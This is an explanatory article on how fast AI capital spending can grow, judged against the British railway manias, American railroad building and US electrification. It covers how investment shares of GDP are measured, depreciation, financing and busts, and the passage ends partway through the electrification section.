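# What Past Investment Booms Suggest About How Fast AI Spending Can Grow

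## Why compare AI spending with past investment booms, and how is a boom measured?

An investment boom is a run of years in which an economy puts an unusually large part of its output into one kind of long-lived asset. Britain and the United States built railways in the nineteenth century, then power stations and grids, and telecom companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Since about 2023 the asset has been the data centre, a building full of computer chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Economists call spending on such assets capital expenditure, or capex. They usually measure a boom by its investment share, which is the sector's capex in a year divided by that year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces.

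Investors compare AI spending with past investment booms to judge whether the spending will be profitable. Forecasters use the comparison to estimate how fast the spending will grow, because nearly everything else in some economic models of AI depends on that growth rate. Past booms are the main evidence of how fast such spending has grown before.

### Why an AI forecast needs an investment path

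In an ordinary growth forecast the workforce changes slowly, because people take two decades to grow up and start work. But if computers can do workers' tasks, a company can add labour by buying chips. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, models this process. In the model, investment pays for chips, chip factories and data centres, and for research that improves chips and software. Together these produce "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Some of it trains more capable systems, which widens the range of tasks that computers can do. The rest runs the trained systems, and more of it gives the economy more "digital workers" for each of those tasks. Output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips.

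Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe AI labour as much more "accumulable" than human labour, which makes the pace of spending important. Consider a hypothetical economy with 100 million workers, where $50,000 of chips and buildings does the work of one more. Spending $500 billion a year would add the equivalent of 10 million workers annually, while spending $5 trillion a year would double the workforce in one year. Output would not double, because tasks that computers cannot yet do would hold up the rest. The model also includes an adjustment cost, the extra cost of adding capital quickly. Even so, two forecasters who agree about what AI can do will disagree about growth in 2030 if one assumes the lower level of spending and the other assumes the higher.

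In Potlogea and Ho's default simulation, the optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24% of gross world product (GWP, the combined GDP of all countries). But the five largest American spenders invested $381 billion that year, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Potlogea and Ho list many possible reasons for the gap and say they cannot identify the main one.

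Past investment booms provide evidence from outside a model of AI spending. They show the peak share (the most that any one sector has taken in a year), the ramp rate (how quickly the share rose) and the duration. They also show that busts have happened repeatedly, which a model leaves out if its investment only ever rises. A modeller can use these figures to test existing results or to calibrate the model, which means choosing its numerical settings to agree with evidence. Either way, the evidence comes from a handful of episodes and records what investors chose to spend on other technologies, so it cannot establish a physical limit.

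### Peak, average and cumulative shares

Suppose a sector's capex over a six-year boom is 1, 2, 4, 3, 1 and 1% of GDP. The peak share, the highest in any single year, is 4%. The average share, the mean over all the years assigned to the boom, is 2%. The cumulative share, the sum of the yearly shares, is 12%. The largest of these figures is six times the smallest, so a writer can make the same boom look large or small by choosing the measure.

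The average is the most fragile of these measures because it depends on which years are counted. Adding two quiet years at the start, at 0.5% each, lowers it to about 1.6%, while counting only the three busiest years raises it to 3%. The average can also be far below the peak. Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox found, in an October 2025 article carried by Advisor Perspectives, that American railway capital spending came close to 6% of GDP at its height but averaged 2.4% over the 1870s and 1880s.

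Cumulative shares cause a worse mistake, because they are easily read as yearly shares. In *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, Odlyzko (2024) writes that the British railway manias of the 1840s and 1860s each involved capital investment of 15 to 20% of GDP. That figure divides several years of spending by one year's GDP. Odlyzko dates most of the financing of the second mania to 1862 through 1866, and spread evenly over those five years, the total comes to 3 or 4% of GDP a year. Reading the cumulative figure as a yearly share would wrongly suggest that Victorian Britain came close to the quarter of output in the AI model. Cumulative shares also depend on which year's GDP is used. If GDP in the invented boom grows by 5% a year, the six years of spending equal 13.5% of the first year's GDP and 10.6% of the last year's. Adding up the yearly shares avoids this problem because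 each year's spending is divided by that year's GDP.

The ramp rate is how fast the investment share rises, in percentage points of GDP per year. In the invented boom, the share goes from 1% to 4% in two years, so the ramp rate is 1.5 points a year. Percentage points are a better unit here than percentage growth, since a sector that goes from 0.01% of GDP to 0.02% has doubled its share but barely affected the rest of the economy.

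Which of two booms ranks higher can depend on whether we measure their size or their speed. *AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026), by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compares data centres with the American housing boom of the 2000s. Housing peaked at 6.6% of GDP, more than twice the 3.1% forecast for data centres in 2027. But the data-centre share grows faster, gaining about 0.85 percentage points a year over its fastest stretch, while housing never gained more than 0.5. The data-centre figures rely on a consensus forecast, so their speed is partly a prediction.

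A bust is the fall in investment after the peak, which in the invented case is from 4% of GDP to 1% in two years. A fall in share prices is a different event, although newspapers use "bubble" for both. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes a financial bubble, in which buyers push an asset's price far above its underlying value, from overbuilding in the real economy, in which companies build more capacity than anyone yet needs. The two usually accompany each other, as they did with American railways and the dot-com companies, but their timing can differ because construction takes time. British railway investment in the 1840s ran a few years behind the planning applications, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. Investment matters more than share prices for a model of AI growth, because a data centre's computing capacity doesn't shrink when its owner's share price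 falls.

### Choices that move the figures

Even when the measure is settled, published figures for a single boom can differ severalfold. Fox's article in Advisor Perspectives gives three figures for the United States in 2025. Investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4.4% of GDP. AI data-centre spending was an estimated 1.3%, extrapolated from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, and capex by the five biggest technology spenders was about 1%.

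Much of the difference lies in which assets count. The 4.4% includes every office laptop and payroll program in the country, and most of it is software. Company capex is narrower but still an imperfect measure of AI spending. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that the capex of the hyperscalers (the few companies that build and run the largest data centres) misses capacity they lease from others and includes projects unrelated to AI. Amazon's total, for instance, includes warehouses. Counting only the largest companies also leaves out smaller builders, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that a group of these outside their five companies spent roughly $40 billion in 2025. The investment in *GATE* is broader than company capex because it includes chip factories and research. These differences in scope explain a little of the gap, but they cannot account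 for a factor of about 65.

Another choice is whether to count total spending or only the excess over the earlier trend. Companies would have kept buying computers without the AI boom, so Epoch AI extends the 2015 to 2022 trend in computer investment as a share of US GDP to the present and attributes any investment above it to AI. It then adds spending on data-centre buildings and an estimate for networking equipment. The method is reasonable for a few years but becomes less accurate after that. It underestimates AI spending if companies cut their ordinary computer purchases to pay for AI, and overestimates it if those purchases would have sped up anyway. Soto and colleagues warn that estimates of this kind may become less reliable as other trends affect the baseline.

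The choice between measuring total spending and measuring only the rise can matter even more for older booms. A chart from the asset manager Vanguard lines up several booms by years since their start and plots only the rise from that point. Railways peak at about 1.3 percentage points and telecoms at about 1.2, so the two look nearly equal, although on Fox's figures American railway capex alone once approached 6% of GDP. Slok also has telecom investment peaking at 1.2% of GDP, but counts just 0.4 points of that as a rise during the boom. Vanguard's figure for the telecom rise is thus three times Slok's, presumably because they define the sector or date the boom's start differently. Total spending is the better guide to how much of its output an economy can devote to one technology, while the rise better indicates how much labour and material had to move from other uses.

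Imported equipment counts in full towards the investment share but adds almost nothing directly to GDP. When an American company buys a server assembled in Mexico, the national accounts record the purchase as investment and then subtract the server as an import, because it was not made in the United States. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, calculate that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports. For the first quarter of 2026, Soto and colleagues estimate that AI spending contributed about 0.73 points, with net imports of computers and parts alone subtracting 0.45, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

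Fox's estimate of AI spending rose by more than official technology investment did. He explains the gap mainly by saying that the official investment figures leave out imported equipment, but they include it. His other suggestion, that AI spending displaced other technology purchases, is more plausible. His estimate is also built on Nvidia's revenue, so it may include chips bound for other countries. A measure of how much an economy can invest in one technology should include imported equipment. For the world as a whole, the treatment of imports doesn't matter, because one country's imports are another's exports.

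Hyperscalers report their capex worldwide, but commentators often divide it by US GDP. Wachter and Wachter do this, get 1.2% for 2025, and note that the ratio is approximate. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that about half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, while Epoch AI assumes a 70% American share when it estimates spending on networking equipment. Applying those shares would reduce the 1.2% to between 0.6 and 0.9%. A comparison with a global model requires dividing by GWP instead, and the five companies spent less than 0.4% of it. That figure somewhat understates worldwide spending because it excludes Chinese builders, among others.

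Shares of GDP are less certain for the nineteenth century, because nobody measured GDP at the time. MeasuringWorth's *What Was the U.K. GDP Then?* explains that the concept dates from the middle of the twentieth century and that the official British series begins in 1948. Economic historians estimate earlier GDP from what the country produced, what it spent and what it earned. The three totals never quite agree, so historians average them or give more weight to the more reliable ones. According to MeasuringWorth's *Notes on Three centuries of UK GDP*, the mid-nineteenth-century series relies on one well-documented year, 1841, for which researchers had worked out a detailed table of the whole economy and a GDP of £527 million. If true GDP in a boom year was 10% below the estimate, railway spending put at 6% of GDP was really 6.7%.

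The spending and GDP figures also have to cover the same territory, so if the spending includes Irish railways, GDP has to include Irish output. All of Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom, and one estimate puts Irish GDP in the mid-1840s at £75 to 85 million, around 15% of the UK total. The Victorian shares are still useful, but a difference of half a percentage point between two railway booms may come entirely from how the figures were reconstructed.

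### Share of total investment

A boom can also be measured as a share of total investment, meaning the capex of all sectors together, instead of as a share of GDP. This helps most when one of the economies being compared is much poorer than the other, because a poor country spends most of its output on food, fuel and clothing and has little left to invest. Suppose a poor country invests 8% of its GDP, half of it in railways, while a rich country invests 25% of its GDP, including 4% of GDP in data centres. Both booms take 4% of GDP, but the railways take half of the poor country's total investment, while the data centres take about a sixth of the rich country's.

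British railways are the standard example. FocusEconomics puts their peak in the 1840s at 7% of GDP and half of all investment, which implies that total investment was only about 14% of GDP. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, US private fixed investment is now between 17 and 18% of GDP, so AI spending would have to reach nearly 9% of GDP to make up half of it. The railway precedent therefore allows a higher ceiling when measured by share of investment than by share of GDP. That ceiling is still well below a quarter of GDP, which would exceed everything that American households and companies together spend on new buildings, equipment and software.

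A sector's share of total investment is an imperfect measure of a boom because the total includes the boom's own spending, and because the share can rise when other sectors spend less. Carpinelli and colleagues found some of this second effect in the United States during 2025, when investment in housing and other structures fell while computer purchases soared. A high share of total investment is best read alongside the sector's share of GDP.

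### What the spending leaves behind

Investment shares measure yearly spending, but output depends on the stock of working capital that the spending builds up. How much builds up depends partly on depreciation, the yearly loss of capital through wear, failure or obsolescence. The table compares two assets in an economy that has constant GDP and invests 3% of it every year for five years. One asset loses 3% of its value a year, roughly like an embankment or a tunnel, and the other loses 30%, closer to a computer chip. Each year's closing stock is the previous stock, less depreciation, plus the new 3%.

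| End of year | Capital if 3% wears out yearly (% of GDP) | Capital if 30% wears out yearly (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 8.3 |

Peak, average and cumulative shares are identical in the two cases, but the first economy, whose capital wears out slowly, ends with capital worth about 14% of GDP, against about 8% in the second, whose capital wears out quickly. If investment then stops for five years, the gap widens, with capital worth 12% of GDP in the first economy and 1.4% in the second. This is why a railway bust could leave a country with a usable network for generations, and why Fox doubts that chips bought in 2025 will be of much use even a decade later.

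Wachter and Wachter apply the same arithmetic to actual spending, assuming that AI capital loses 25% of its value a year and other capital 7%. At those rates, the five companies accounted for 3.3% of American private investment in 2022 but owned only 0.9% of the capital stock. The 25% rate corresponds to a useful life of four years, which is debatable. Carpinelli and colleagues note that owners can extend the life of older chips by moving them to less demanding work. Computing prices also fall, so a dollar spent on replacements buys more computing than a dollar spent on the original equipment did. Computing power can therefore grow even when the value of the stock does not.

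When capital is short-lived, a high investment share can also mean that spending is mostly replacing what wears out. After year five, the economy with the slow-wearing asset needs to spend about 0.4% of GDP a year to hold its stock steady, while the economy with chips needs to spend 2.5%, nearly as much as it spent during the boom.

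## How large were the railway booms, and what ended them?

Britain had three railway booms, in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s. American railroad building lasted longer and came in waves, from the end of the Civil War in 1865 until the 1890s. This section starts with the British boom of the 1840s, known as the Railway Mania, because it reached the highest share of GDP and has detailed yearly figures.

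### Deposits, calls and a two-year lag

A company that wanted to build a railway in Britain needed an Act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Promoters surveyed a route, submitted their plans by 30 November and argued for them before parliamentary committees in the next session. Nearly all the money came from private individuals. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Odlyzko (2010) contrasts this with other countries, including the United States, where governments helped to pay for the lines.

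Investors paid for their shares in instalments. On a £20 share they typically put down a deposit of £1, which covered the surveys and the parliamentary hearings. If Parliament approved the line, the directors demanded the other £19 in stages, known as "calls", as construction went on. A shareholder who ignored a call risked a lawsuit or the loss of the shares. Someone with £100 could therefore buy five shares outright, or put deposits on a hundred and owe another £1,900 over the next few years.

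*Leveraging the British Railway Mania* (Campbell, 2010) examines railway securities on the London Stock Exchange between 1843 and 1850. During the boom, investors had paid in, on average, less than a tenth of what they had promised. The exchange listed almost 200 new railways at the peak, but the money deposited would have paid for only about twenty. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) cites an 1845 count by the *Economist*, which put the nominal capital of the schemes of 1844 and 1845 at £692 million, more than the country's GDP, and their deposits at £78 million. Railway companies invested £158 million between 1845 and 1850, less than a quarter of the nominal total. A forecast of construction based on the announced schemes would therefore have been far too high.

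The instalments also explain why construction peaked so long after share prices did. Prices roughly doubled between the start of 1843 and the summer of 1845, then fell for four years. Parliament kept approving lines after the fall began, authorising 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and a record 4,538 in 1846. The 1846 figure was so high because promoters had submitted that year's plans in November 1845, only weeks after the frenzy peaked. Work usually began about a year after approval and took several years, so the heaviest calls came in 1847, when railway shares had been falling for two years.

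### From 1% to 7% of GDP in three years

The pounds and mileage in this table come from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations*, and the percentages follow from his figures for GDP and total investment.

| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | Share of GDP (%) | Share of total investment (%) | Miles of railway open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 18 | 2,044 |
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 17 | 2,148 |
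| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 28 | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2 | 43 | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3 | 50 | 3,945 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7 | 47 | 5,345 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2 | 41 | 6,032 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5 | 28 | 6,621 |
| 1851 | 9.9 | 1.8 | 22 | 6,890 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 18 | 7,336 |

The investment share rose by more than two percentage points a year between 1844 and 1847. FocusEconomics and many others repeat the claim that railways took 7% of GDP and half of all investment. Those figures very likely come from the 1847 row. Odlyzko took the table's numbers from the economic historian B. R. Mitchell's reference books, chiefly *British Historical Statistics* (1988).

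The 7% figure is more reliable than the estimate that railways took half of the country's fixed investment. Railway companies published accounts, and from 1843 the government collected statistics from them, so Odlyzko considers the uncertainty about railway spending small. But he describes the estimates of total fixed investment as "just educated guesses". If the true total for 1847 was £100 million instead of £88 million, railways took 44% of it.

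Published estimates of the GDP share also differ. Campbell reports earlier estimates from *The Coming of the Railway and United Kingdom Economic Growth* (Mitchell, 1964), which put railway spending at 5.7% of GDP in 1846, 6.7% in 1847 and 4.7% in 1848. These figures are higher than the table's for 1846 and lower for the next two years, but the three-year totals differ by only about one percentage point. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when the companies spent the money.

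The peak also depends on how GDP is defined. Odlyzko's figures are "at factor cost", which leaves out taxes on goods such as customs duties. His GDP for 1841 is £481 million, while MeasuringWorth gives £527 million. Raising his 1847 GDP in the same proportion would lower the peak from 7.3% to about 6.6%. These estimates all fall between 6.5% and 7.5%, so the choice among them doesn't change the general picture.

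The table's figures for 1845 to 1849 average 5.0%. *Railways*, a history blog post by richardjohnbr (2008), gives about 4.5% of gross national product, which also includes income from abroad, for the same years.

### Where the money and workers came from

Although railways took half of all investment, investment outside the railways also grew, rising from £25 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847 by Odlyzko's figures. Total investment rose over the same three years from 6% of GDP to nearly 15%. Part of that rise was recovery from a depression, because total investment had already reached 10% of GDP in 1839. Even so, Britain raised its overall rate of investment well beyond its previous high to pay for railways.

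Mitchell attributes the increase partly to new saving, mainly by people who had been eager to own railway shares in 1845. Investors also brought money home from abroad, and businesses cut other investment, probably most of all in inventories. Odlyzko's totals cover fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, so a cut in inventories would not appear in them.

Railway construction employed about 172,000 men a year between 1845 and 1849, according to richardjohnbr, nearly three times the average for 1831 to 1870. They made up roughly 3% of the male workforce, and their wages came to £11 million a year, or 2% of national output. Railways used about 18% of the country's pig iron between 1844 and 1851, and 25% to 30% of its bricks in the 1840s. The construction workforce shrank as quickly as it had grown, to under 36,000 by 1852.

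These figures are useful evidence of how fast an economy can redirect its resources, but most of the work was digging and carrying, which a farm labourer could learn quickly. An industry that depends on scarce skills or specialised factories might not be able to expand as fast.

### Why the spending stopped

New approvals fell first. Parliament authorised 1,354 miles of railway in 1847, less than a third of the 1846 total, and only 8 miles in 1850. Construction would therefore have slowed around the end of the decade even without a financial crisis.

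The crisis of 1847 made the fall steeper. Morgan and Narron (2015), in *Crisis Chronicles*, trace the crisis to a harvest failure in England and Ireland. Britain paid for large food imports in gold, which drained the Bank of England's reserves. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 limited the banknotes the Bank could issue without gold behind them, so the Bank tightened credit. Then the prospect of a good harvest lowered food prices in the spring of 1847, and speculators who had bought at high prices took heavy losses.

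Railway shareholders were facing their largest calls in the same months. Campbell notes that a parliamentary committee later listed the scale of railway investment among several causes of the crisis. It's hard to say how much it contributed. The calls took cash from people who might have lent it to merchants, but the country suddenly had to buy food abroad and would have been short of gold anyway. The crisis's effect on the railways is clearer. Shareholders who could no longer borrow easily struggled to pay their calls, and some sold one railway share to meet the call on another, which pushed prices down further. In October 1848 several leading companies announced that they would not build much of what they had planned.

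Railway investment fell by 70% between 1847 and 1850, but companies still spent as much in 1850 as in 1845, and more than in any year before 1845. Odlyzko explains that they had already spent so much on unfinished lines that completing them for a small return was better than getting nothing. Shareholders' legal commitment to pay calls on their shares also slowed the bust, but companies still abandoned about half of the mileage that Parliament had authorised during the boom.

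### Disappointing returns

As the new lines opened, it became clear that many would never earn what their promoters had promised. They cost more to build and run than expected, and they attracted less traffic. The capital invested in British railways nearly tripled between 1845 and 1850, from £88.5 million to £245.8 million, while revenue only doubled, from £6.1 million to £12.7 million. Revenue in 1850 was about 5% of the capital invested, and the companies still had to pay for staff, fuel and repairs out of it.

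Revenue per mile of line fell by more than a quarter between 1845 and 1848. That drop exaggerates the problem, because a line that opened in December added its full mileage to the year's total but only a few weeks of receipts. But revenue per mile did not return to its 1845 level until the second half of the 1850s.

Odlyzko attributes much of the misjudgement to investors' mistaken belief that most of the money would come from people travelling the whole way between large cities. The average train journey in the mid-1840s was about 15 miles. The directors of the Grand Junction Railway, which ran north from Birmingham, had noticed the importance of short trips within weeks of opening in 1837, and newspapers regularly printed figures from which anyone could have worked it out. Promoters still kept proposing "direct" lines between cities already linked by rail. These lines split the long-distance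 traffic, which was smaller than investors had assumed, and often missed the towns in between that would have supplied most of the passengers.

Competition made the overbuilding worse. If an established railway left a district alone, a rival might build there and take its customers, so it had a reason to build first, even if the new branch would earn little. Each company could be acting sensibly for itself while the industry as a whole built too much.

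Historians disagree about how foolish the shareholders were. Odlyzko calls the boom a "collective hallucination", because public information was enough to show that demand would fall short. Campbell finds that the prices of new railway shares implied dividends that "were not exceptionally high". Buyers doubled their money on the first day of trading mostly because their deposits were so small, and their gains would have been fairly modest if they had paid in full at the start. Both findings can be true, because an investor can make a moderate forecast from the healthy dividends that older railways were paying in 1845 and still be badly wrong because a thousand other schemes rely on the same forecast.

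The losses were large whichever view is right. Railway shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Investors had hoped for dividends of 10%, when safe government bonds paid about 3%. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) cites an estimate that ordinary railway shares paid an average of 2.8% from 1849 to 1858. Railway bonds and preference shares, whose owners were paid before ordinary shareholders, did much better, paying about 5% in 1850 with hardly any defaults. The capital as a whole was therefore more productive than the ordinary dividends suggest.

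### What the 1840s boom left behind

The boom was the most intense phase of a much longer build-out. By 1852 Britain had 7,336 miles of railway in use, more than three times as many as in 1844. Railway revenue doubled again during the 1850s, to £26.4 million in 1860, although the network grew by less than 60% over the decade. Investment stayed above its pre-boom level, averaging about 1.5% of GDP a year from 1851 to 1860, compared with 1% in 1843 and 1844, as companies extended their lines and bought more rolling stock. richardjohnbr notes that over 60% of the capital that British railways raised between 1825 and 1875 came after 1850.

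Some of the track was surplus. The economist Mark Casson compared the British network with a hypothetical one that a single planner might have laid out, and estimated that better planning could have saved 25 to 35% of the mileage and cost. The network eventually reached about 20,000 miles, so the saving would have been 5,000 to 7,000 miles. His estimate covers the network's whole history, not just the 1840s.

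Odlyzko (2016) accepts that the system was wasteful but doubts that planners in the 1840s would have done better. They would have shared the mistaken ideas about traffic that misled investors, and might have built an even less efficient network, as some experts argued in the early 1850s. Casson's figure is best read as the waste from building before anyone understood the demand, only part of which better organisation could have avoided.

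### The 1830s boom repaid its investors

Investors in 1845 had a reason for their confidence, since another railway boom ten years earlier had turned out well after a crash in share prices.

Speculation peaked in 1835 and 1836, and share prices then collapsed, but railway investment kept rising for another two years. In the series used in the table above, it rose from £3.3 million in 1836 to £10.7 million in 1838 and £11.0 million in 1839. In both 1838 and 1839 it was about 2% of GDP and a fifth of all investment, and it stayed at 1% of GDP or more until 1843. Britain was in a depression for most of this period, with high interest rates and repeated financial panics. Odlyzko estimates that total investment reached about £70 million by the end of 1843, roughly twice what investors had originally committed, because most lines cost double their estimates.

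Shareholders kept paying for much the same reasons as in the 1840s. They had committed to the calls and already had a lot of money in half-built lines. Some shares even sold at negative prices, with sellers paying buyers to take over the remaining calls. In January 1840, the stock market valued a large group of railways, excluding the three most successful, at £14.9 million, although shareholders had put £18.0 million into them.

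A lucky investor who bought one £50 share in the London and South Western Railway and took up every later offer of new shares had paid in £95.50 by the end of 1843, nearly double the original commitment. The holding was then worth £172, and by the second half of 1844 it was paying dividends of 9.7% a year on the money invested. Yet for most of the time from mid-1835 to the end of 1837, the market price had been below the amount paid in.

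Most companies did worse than this one. Dividends on a group of 52 established railways rose from an average of 4.3% of paid-in capital in early 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847. A contemporary estimate put the return on all railway capital, including loans, at only 3.9% in 1844. Government bonds paid 3%, so investors earned little extra for a decade of risk. It is fair to say that the railways repaid their investors, but the writer who saw "triumphant successes" in 1845 was exaggerating.

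Costs overran in both the 1830s and the 1840s, but the demand forecasts of the 1830s were remarkably accurate, unlike those of the 1840s. According to Odlyzko, the earlier forecasts rested on several false assumptions whose errors happened to cancel out. The companies of the 1830s also had the best routes to themselves, including London to Birmingham, and those of the 1840s had to build around them. John Stuart Mill and other informed sceptics had expected many of the early lines to fail, and their reasoning was sound. Nobody could have told from the fall in share prices in 1837 whether the railways would be profitable. Most of the construction came after that crash, so a forecaster who took it as the end of the boom would have been wrong.

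### The hidden borrowing of the 1860s

Britain's last great railway boom, in the 1860s, added about 5,000 miles to a network of 10,000, roughly as much as the boom of the 1840s had. It cost £180 million between the end of 1860 and the end of 1870, about the same in pounds as the earlier boom. But GDP had grown to around £900 million, so the spending was a smaller share of the economy. Railway construction employed an average of 106,000 men a year from 1862 to 1866, compared with 172,000 in the late 1840s.

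The yearly share of GDP is less certain for this boom than for the earlier ones. Spreading the whole sum over the five busiest years gives 3 to 4%, as the previous section showed. The official capital figures that Odlyzko reproduces give a lower share. They rose by £107 million between 1860 and 1865, or about 2.4% of GDP a year, and by another £74 million in the next five years. But they miss some of the financing, so the true share is probably between the two estimates. Either way, this boom reached perhaps half the peak share of the 1840s.

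The railway boom of the 1860s was financed differently because investors remembered their earlier losses. They wanted bonds and preference shares and avoided ordinary shares, while Parliament limited how much a railway could borrow so that every approved line would have a solid base of shareholders' money. Construction contractors, lawyers and financiers found ways around the limits. Official figures record £182 million of new capital between 1860 and 1870, of which only £39 million came from ordinary shares. The people who bore the risk could not see much of it. High interest rates did little to slow the boom because many borrowers expected to repay with other people's money.

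The 1860s boom ended in two stages. In May 1866 the collapse of Overend, Gurney, a large London finance house, set off a banking panic, and railway shares fell. They fell almost as far again in early 1867, when investors discovered how much debt some of the major companies had built up. Railway investment peaked in 1865 and 1866 and reached its low in 1869. It fell much sooner after the financial crash than it had in the earlier booms, probably because builders relied on a constant supply of new loans, which lenders could stop making, whereas shareholders in the 1840s had promised their money years ahead.

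### The United States, 1865 to the 1890s

American railroads had much less share capital than British companies and depended even more on borrowing. Large parts of the industry went bankrupt several times during the century. Federal and state governments supported construction with land and loans, and British, Dutch and German investors bought large amounts of railroad bonds. The companies used this money to expand the network from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to more than 160,000 in 1890.

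In the crisis of 1873, the Vienna stock market crashed in May, and European investors became reluctant to buy more American bonds. Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had committed itself to financing the Northern Pacific Railway, could not sell enough of the railway's bonds and failed in September. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days. Companies had laid more than 7,000 miles of track in the best year of the early 1870s, but laid fewer than 2,000 in 1875.

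Construction recovered after a few years and reached a much higher peak of nearly 13,000 miles in 1887. It had already fallen a long way when the panic of 1893 began. British lending had weakened after the near-failure of Barings, a London bank, in 1890, and many foreign investors feared that the United States would abandon the gold standard and repay them in dollars that were worth less. By the middle of 1894, companies that owned about a quarter of American railway mileage were bankrupt and run by court-appointed managers. Unlike the crisis of 1873, which cut short a boom, the crisis of 1893 turned an existing slowdown into a collapse.

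### Why the American shares differ

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) writes in *Financing the AI Buildout* that American railroad investment averaged about 2.4% of GDP between 1865 and 1890, but does not name a source. That average is compatible with the peak of nearly 6% that Justin Fox reports.

An average share of 2.4% a year over 26 years adds up to about 62%. If the six busiest years averaged 5%, the other twenty averaged about 1.6%. Those twenty include the slump after 1873, when little was built.

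The estimated peak of close to 6% is harder to confirm, because nobody recorded yearly investment at the time. Fishlow notes in *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910* that the only continuous series for the industry is the mileage in operation. Figures for its capital stock do not begin until the 1880s, after the fastest growth. For earlier years, historians estimate spending from mileage and costs, or from company accounts. The accounts are unreliable because promoters often issued shares for far more than a line cost to build.

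New mileage gives a rough check on the peak share of GDP invested in railways. The network grew by an average of 5,000 miles a year between 1865 and 1890, and the 1887 peak was about 2.6 times that. At the period's average cost per mile and average GDP, investment in a year like 1887 would have been about 6% of GDP. But GDP in 1887 was well above the period's average, which would lower the share, perhaps to between 4 and 5%. Spending on locomotives, stations and second tracks is not counted in new mileage and could raise the share again. A peak of 6% is therefore possible, but it is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

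British railway investment averaged 2.1% of GDP from 1835 to 1860, a period that includes two booms and the quiet years around them. That is slightly below the American average, even though the British share reached 7.3% in 1847.

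## How quickly was electrification paid for?

Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, before American railroad building had reached its peak. Electricity then took about half a century to reach most of the country's factories and homes. Even in the busiest year, power companies spent only about 1% of GDP on new plant.

Electric utilities, factory owners and households each paid for part of electrification. Utilities built generating stations and the lines that carried current to customers. Factory owners bought electric motors and later put up new buildings to suit them. Households paid electricians to wire their homes, then bought lamps, irons and refrigerators.

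Only the utilities left a continuous record of their spending. Official statistics count factory motors as machinery, house wiring as part of the cost of housing, and household appliances as consumption rather than investment. Published shares for "electrification" therefore usually, but not always, cover only utilities.

Utilities spent most of their construction money on power lines. According to the industry's trade association, construction spending was $811 million in 1929, with about a third going to power stations and nearly three-fifths to lines. Morehouse, an industry economist, reproduces these figures in *Regularization of Business Investment in the Electric Utility Industry* (1954).

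### A peak of about 1% of GDP in 1924

*Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities* (Ulmer, 1960) has the most complete series, which estimates the yearly capex of privately owned electric utilities from 1881 to 1950. It excludes land, municipal plants and customer-owned generators. The table adds up this spending over five-year periods and compares it with gross national product (GNP), which was very close to GDP. GNP figures from 1919 onward come from NBER's *Gross National Product in Current Prices for United States*. Earlier figures are approximate and based on work by the economists Simon Kuznets and John Kendrick.

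| Period | Utility capex ($ million) | GNP ($ billion) | Average share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898–1902 | 295 | 94 | 0.3 |
| 1903–1907 | 510 | 130 | 0.4 |
| 1908–1912 | 1,025 | 172 | 0.6 |
| 1913–1917 | 857 | 227 | 0.4 |
| 1918–1922 | 1,213 | 381 | 0.3 |
| 1923–1927 | 3,574 | 446 | 0.8 |
| 1928–1932 | 2,821 | 409 | 0.7 |
| 1933–1937 | 1,202 | 342 | 0.4 |

Before the 1920s, five-year totals are more reliable than single-year figures. For most of that time, Ulmer calculated a total for each period from the value of plant that utilities reported to the census, then divided it among the years. He tested the method on the 1920s, when utilities also reported their spending directly. His total for 1923 to 1927 was within 1% of what they reported, but his estimates for single years between 1921 and 1932 were off by 16% on average. The GNP figures have the same weakness. Historical Statistics of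 the United States (2006) warns that the economists who estimated GNP for years before 1929 were interested in long-run trends and did not intend their yearly figures to be used for dating recessions precisely.

Ulmer's yearly figures fall from $259 million in 1912 to $149 million in 1913, but much of that drop may be an artefact of his method. He divided the 1908–1912 total by assuming that generating capacity grew along a smooth upward curve, which pushes spending towards the end of the period. The next period, which begins in 1913, has a lower total. Investment probably did weaken, but the 1912 peak is estimated rather than measured.

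The yearly figures for the 1920s are much better. By Ulmer's estimates, utility investment rose from 0.38% of GNP in 1921 to 0.53% in 1922, 0.83% in 1923 and a peak of 0.93% in 1924, then declined gradually to 0.68% in 1928. Two other estimates in Morehouse's tables also peak in 1924, at 0.97% and 1.07%.

### Published figures of 1.1% and 4%

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that electrification spending averaged 1.1% of GDP between 1905 and 1925. Ulmer's series implies an average of about 0.5% for those years, and even its peak year is below 1.1%. The two figures are compatible only if Van Nieuwerburgh's covers much more than private utilities.

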